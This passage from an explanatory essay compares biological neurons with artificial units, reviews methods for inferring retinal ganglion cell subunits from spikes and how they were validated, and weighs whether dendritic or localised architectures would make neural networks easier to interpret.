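The premises are roughly true, although Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, calls artificial units "simple summators only loosely modeled on neurons". The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model has only the features its makers copied. McCulloch and Pitts left out the neuron's branches, and later designers mostly did not put them back. According to Fitch, comprehensive lists of what else a neuron can do, such as multiplying signals in its dendrites, existed by the 1990s, but the standard artificial unit never included these operations.

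An analogy can help when we have to guess at something that we can't inspect. Finding the inner stages of a cell took decades of recordings because nobody had the cell's equation. For an ordinary artificial neuron we do have the equation, y = f(w·x + b), and it contains one weighted sum and one function. Training changes w and b, and it can be very hard to say what the resulting neuron responds to, but training never adds a step. (A processor may add up the products in blocks, which creates intermediate sums. Addition is linear, so apart from rounding, these sums are not inner stages.)

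Fitch draws a different conclusion from the same biology. If a cell has about the processing capacity of an entire neural network from the 1990s, then models made of point neurons omit much of what a brain does. This argument holds only if artificial neurons have no inner stages.

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) notes that areas of the cortex differ in their cell layers, and so proposes replacing the uniform transformer with structurally different modules for vision, hearing, memory and other functions. One of the main examples is the convolutional network, which has local receptive fields and learned to recognise images from less data than later architectures needed. This result supports using convolutional networks for images, and would do so equally well if the visual cortex worked in some other way. It is weak evidence about whether a module that copies the auditory cortex would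 do well.

### Better counterparts for a cortical neuron

A cortical neuron may correspond to something larger or more complicated than an ordinary artificial neuron. There are at least three candidates:

| Counterpart | Branch | Soma | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small subnetwork | a hidden neuron | the last neuron | one activation |
| Gated neuron | the gate value g or the sum u | the product | one activation |
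| Transformer block | an attention head or a neuron | the addition to the residual stream | a vector at each token |

The two-layer model of a pyramidal cell and the deep networks that imitate simulated cells both treat a cell as a small subnetwork. But a branch sends its signal to one soma, whereas a hidden neuron usually feeds every neuron in the next layer. If 100 hidden neurons feed 50 others, each hidden neuron would have to be a branch of 50 cells, so by the wiring rule its activation is not internal to any of them. The comparison works for the exclusive-or network, where the hidden neurons feed a single neuron, and for dendritic units designed with this structure.

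A cell's output also depends on recent input. The network that imitated a layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors used the previous 153 milliseconds of input, while an ordinary subnetwork's output depends only on its current input. A cell's spikes also travel back into its dendrites, which has no equivalent in a feedforward network.

A gated neuron has too few branches to resemble a whole biological neuron. It multiplies two values computed from the same input, whereas a biological neuron roughly adds the signals from many branches that receive different inputs. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, unlike a firing rate.

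The gated neuron has more in common with a single NMDA receptor. One can rewrite the earlier formula for the receptor's unblocked share as

G = σ(0.077V + 1.27)

where σ is the same logistic function as in Swish. The receptor's response to glutamate is multiplied by G, much as the gated neuron multiplies u by a smooth function of g. But the receptor's current feeds back on V and so on G, whereas a gated neuron's activation has no effect on its own g.

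A transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a layer of neurons, has many inner stages whose results add up in the residual stream. But its output is far wider than a cell's. If a cell fires once per second on average and other cells can detect the timing to the nearest millisecond, its spikes can carry at most about 11 bits per second. A vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers has room for 16,000 bits at every token. The block's input also remains available to later blocks in the residual stream. A cell's inner stages are hard to see from outside largely because its output is so narrow, and this doesn't apply to a block in the same way.

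### Finding subunits from spikes

Neuroscientists' methods for finding a cell's parts are more useful for artificial networks than the analogy between neurons and artificial units. In the retina, for example, bipolar cells pass signals from the light receptors to ganglion cells. A bipolar cell's output is rectified, so a decrease in one cell's signal does not cancel an increase in another's. A ganglion cell's receptive field, the part of the image that affects it, therefore contains several regions, called subunits, that each respond separately.

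Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, model a ganglion cell's firing rate as

rate = h(Σ_n w_n e^(K_n·X))

Here X lists the brightness of each pixel relative to grey, K_n is the filter of subunit n, w_n is the subunit's strength, and h is a function that levels off for strong input.

Consider an example with two pixels, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and strengths of 1. The sum is e⁰ + e⁰ = 2 for a grey screen, (0, 0), and e² + e⁻² ≈ 7.52 for one bright and one dark pixel, (2, −2). A cell that added the two pixels before applying any nonlinearity would get a total of 0 for both images and could not tell them apart.

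To find the filters, the researchers show the retina random flicker and collect the images that preceded a spike. If the pixel values are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, an image X occurs with a frequency proportional to e^(−|X|²/2). Multiplying this by one subunit's response gives

e^(−|X|²/2) · e^(K_n·X) = e^(|K_n|²/2) · e^(−|X − K_n|²/2)

The last factor describes a bell-shaped cloud of images centred on K_n. If we ignore h, the images that preceded spikes therefore form one cloud per subunit, centred on that subunit's filter, which is why clustering can find the filters.

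The algorithm starts with a guess for each filter. It divides every image among the subunits in proportion to w_n e^(K_n·X), so it assigns 98% of the image (2, −2) to the first subunit and 2% to the second. It then moves each filter to the weighted average of its images and repeats both steps. The researchers fit h afterwards.

They applied this to macaque ganglion cells that respond to darkening, using 24 minutes of flicker. With one subunit, the method returned the ordinary receptive field. Each further subunit usually split an existing one in two. They chose the number of subunits, typically four to six, that best predicted spikes in data left out of the fitting.

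Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, used a different method on salamander retinas. They put the images that preceded spikes into a matrix S, with one column per spike, and approximated it as

S ≈ M·H

Each column of M is a pattern of pixels, and H gives the amount of each pattern in each image. The entries of M can't be negative, which favours compact patterns. The algorithm alternates between finding the best H for the current M and the best M for the current H.

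This works because a bright pixel and a dark one cancel when a subunit adds them, so the images that activate the subunit tend to have both pixels bright. Pixels in different subunits aren't linked in this way. The method returned 20 patterns per cell. The compact ones were closely related to firing, and the rest looked like noise.

### Are the recovered subunits real?

Liu, Schreyer and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated cell with five overlapping subunits, and the method recovered all five from 3,500 spikes. They then recorded from individual bipolar cells and ganglion cells at the same time. For 9 of 17 bipolar cells, the receptive field closely matched a subunit that the method found from a ganglion cell's spikes alone. The matches were better than chance, and the other bipolar cells may not have been connected to the recorded ganglion cells.

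This is much stronger evidence than a good prediction of firing, because it compares the subunits with something the method never used. It also shows that these subunits are upstream cells rather than dendritic branches. The method treats everything between the image and the spikes as one unit, so it can't locate a nonlinear step within that unit.

In the retina, the small subnetwork is a good comparison, and it also captures how one hidden neuron can feed several others. Shah and colleagues found that neighbouring ganglion cells seemed to share subunits. When they fitted four cells together, 12 subunits predicted the responses about as well as 15 fitted separately.

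The subunits inferred for the ganglion cell were larger and fewer than the bipolar cells that feed a cell of its type, probably because each subunit combined several bipolar cells. A simulated cell with realistic inputs also gave merged subunits when the pixels were as coarse as in the experiment. With finer pixels, even 97 minutes of data gave one subunit that looked like the whole receptive field and others that were mostly noise, until the researchers added a preference for compact shapes.

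Such preferences raise the question of how much of the structure comes from the method. *Accelerated spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization reveals coordinated ganglion cell subunit mosaics* presents a much faster version of the factorisation. One of its reviewers worried that the setting that favours sparse patterns might have been increased until the expected subunits appeared, and suggested splitting the data in half to check whether both halves gave the same subunits.

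Shah and colleagues also tested their model with images designed to have no effect on a cell that adds up its inputs linearly. In the two-pixel example, such a cell has the filter (1, 1). The image (3, −1) is the sum of (1, 1), which affects the cell, and (2, −2), which does not. Removing (1, 1) leaves (2, −2), an image to which the linear cell can't respond. Real ganglion cells responded reliably to images made this way. A model with one subunit failed to predict the responses, with average correlations of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 in three retinas. Predictions improved as subunits were added and levelled off at about four to six.

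This shows that the cells combine their inputs nonlinearly, but a much simpler model can do so too. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) describe each image by its average brightness within the receptive field and its contrast, the standard deviation of the brightness there. The image (2, −2) has an average of 0 and a contrast of 2, while a grey screen has 0 for both, so the model can distinguish them without subunits. On recordings from marmosets, a standard subunit model did not outperform it.

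The exact layout can still matter. When Liu, Schreyer and colleagues shuffled pixels among the subunits they had found, predictions for salamander cells got worse. But a model that predicts well doesn't have to contain the right parts, as the transcoders also showed.

The methods also need random flicker, because correlations in natural images could look like subunits. They assume that processing before the subunits is close to linear. This is at best an approximation, because Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, identify two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer retina that contribute significantly to its output and to responses to natural images. The methods also assume that the cell combines its inputs nonlinearly, because otherwise there are no separate subunits to find.

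### Applying these methods to artificial networks

If we feed independent, normally distributed numbers directly into an ordinary artificial neuron, the inputs that activate it differ from the others only along its weight vector w. The clustering therefore has no second direction to find, which agrees with the equation. If we feed random images into the bottom of the network, the method may find several subunits, but they will reflect the layers below, as they do in the retina.

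The filters these methods find don't establish that a unit has branches. For the exclusive-or unit, which computes |x1 − x2|, clustering would tend to find two filters, one along (1, −1) and one along (−1, 1). It would find the same two if the unit had no branches and just dropped the sign of x1 − x2.

In an artificial network, researchers can test a connection's effect directly by switching it off and running the same input again. They can also read the contributions of individual units, as *DUNE* and CODEC do. Inferring subunits from outputs is mainly useful when the weights are unavailable, or for testing the inference methods on a network whose parts are known.

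Such tests are worthwhile because familiar methods can give misleading results even when every part is visible. Seol describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,510 transistors that was used in early home computers. Removing certain transistors stopped one video game but not another, because those transistors performed general operations that only one of the games needed. This made them look specific to that game. The methods also did not recover the chip's functional blocks, such as its arithmetic unit. Researchers could similarly mistake a neuron in a language model for one specific to a behaviour if removing it damages that behaviour and spares another.

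### Inspecting networks with branches

Dendritic units would require researchers to record networks differently. Most tools record what one layer passes to the next. In the earlier example of 4 units with 4 branches each, such a recording would contain 4 numbers and miss the 16 branch values. To find out why a unit was active, researchers would have to record those too. Sending all of them elsewhere for monitoring would undo the reduction in communication while the monitoring was running, although monitoring a small sample of inputs might be enough.

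Branches could be easier to understand than ordinary neurons if each one receives only a few inputs. A branch with 10 inputs has a contribution vector with 10 entries, compared with 1,000 for a neuron that receives input from a whole layer. This advantage would come from the sparse wiring, since a small neuron with the same 10 inputs would be just as easy to understand. Adding the branches together could make the unit's output harder to interpret, because different branches may respond to unrelated things. The studies that compared dendritic and ordinary networks focused on accuracy, efficiency and robustness, so it remains open whether dendritic units are easier to interpret overall.

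Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose going further, with hardware that has more capable nodes and less communication between them. They expect such systems to be easier to interpret than today's networks and still competitive on smaller datasets. They did not build or test one. Their argument is another analogy, this time with simpler statistical models such as

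y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each input has its own function here, so one can see exactly what it contributes. The basic version can't represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

More capable nodes could bring back the complexity the design is meant to remove. A node with 10 inputs has 45 possible pairs, 120 possible triples and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more inputs. If it uses many of them, knowing that the computation happens inside one node helps little. Seet and colleagues recognise this and want training to penalise complicated interactions. But the penalty may then be what makes the system readable, and one could apply a similar penalty to a network on ordinary hardware.

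Brain-Inspired Modular Training, the most relevant experiment cited, gives the neurons of an ordinary network positions and penalises long connections between them. It reportedly made networks more modular and easier to interpret, with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small. The positions exist only in software, so the result supports local wiring rather than new hardware.

The comparison of six kinds of hardware is also qualitative. It rates properties such as energy efficiency from "very low" to "high", and labels three of the six speculative. These ratings may help in choosing what to build, but they don't measure interpretability.

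The brain is the main working example of the design they have in mind, and Seet and colleagues concede that it is hard to call interpretable. They attribute this to a mismatch between what neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics. An artificial design could restrict its nodes to simpler functions, but it would lose some of the extra capability meant to make up for the limited communication. They also point out that doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating a specific part of the brain. But they acknowledge that controlling a system is different from understanding it, and researchers can already steer ordinary language models by adding a vector to their activations.
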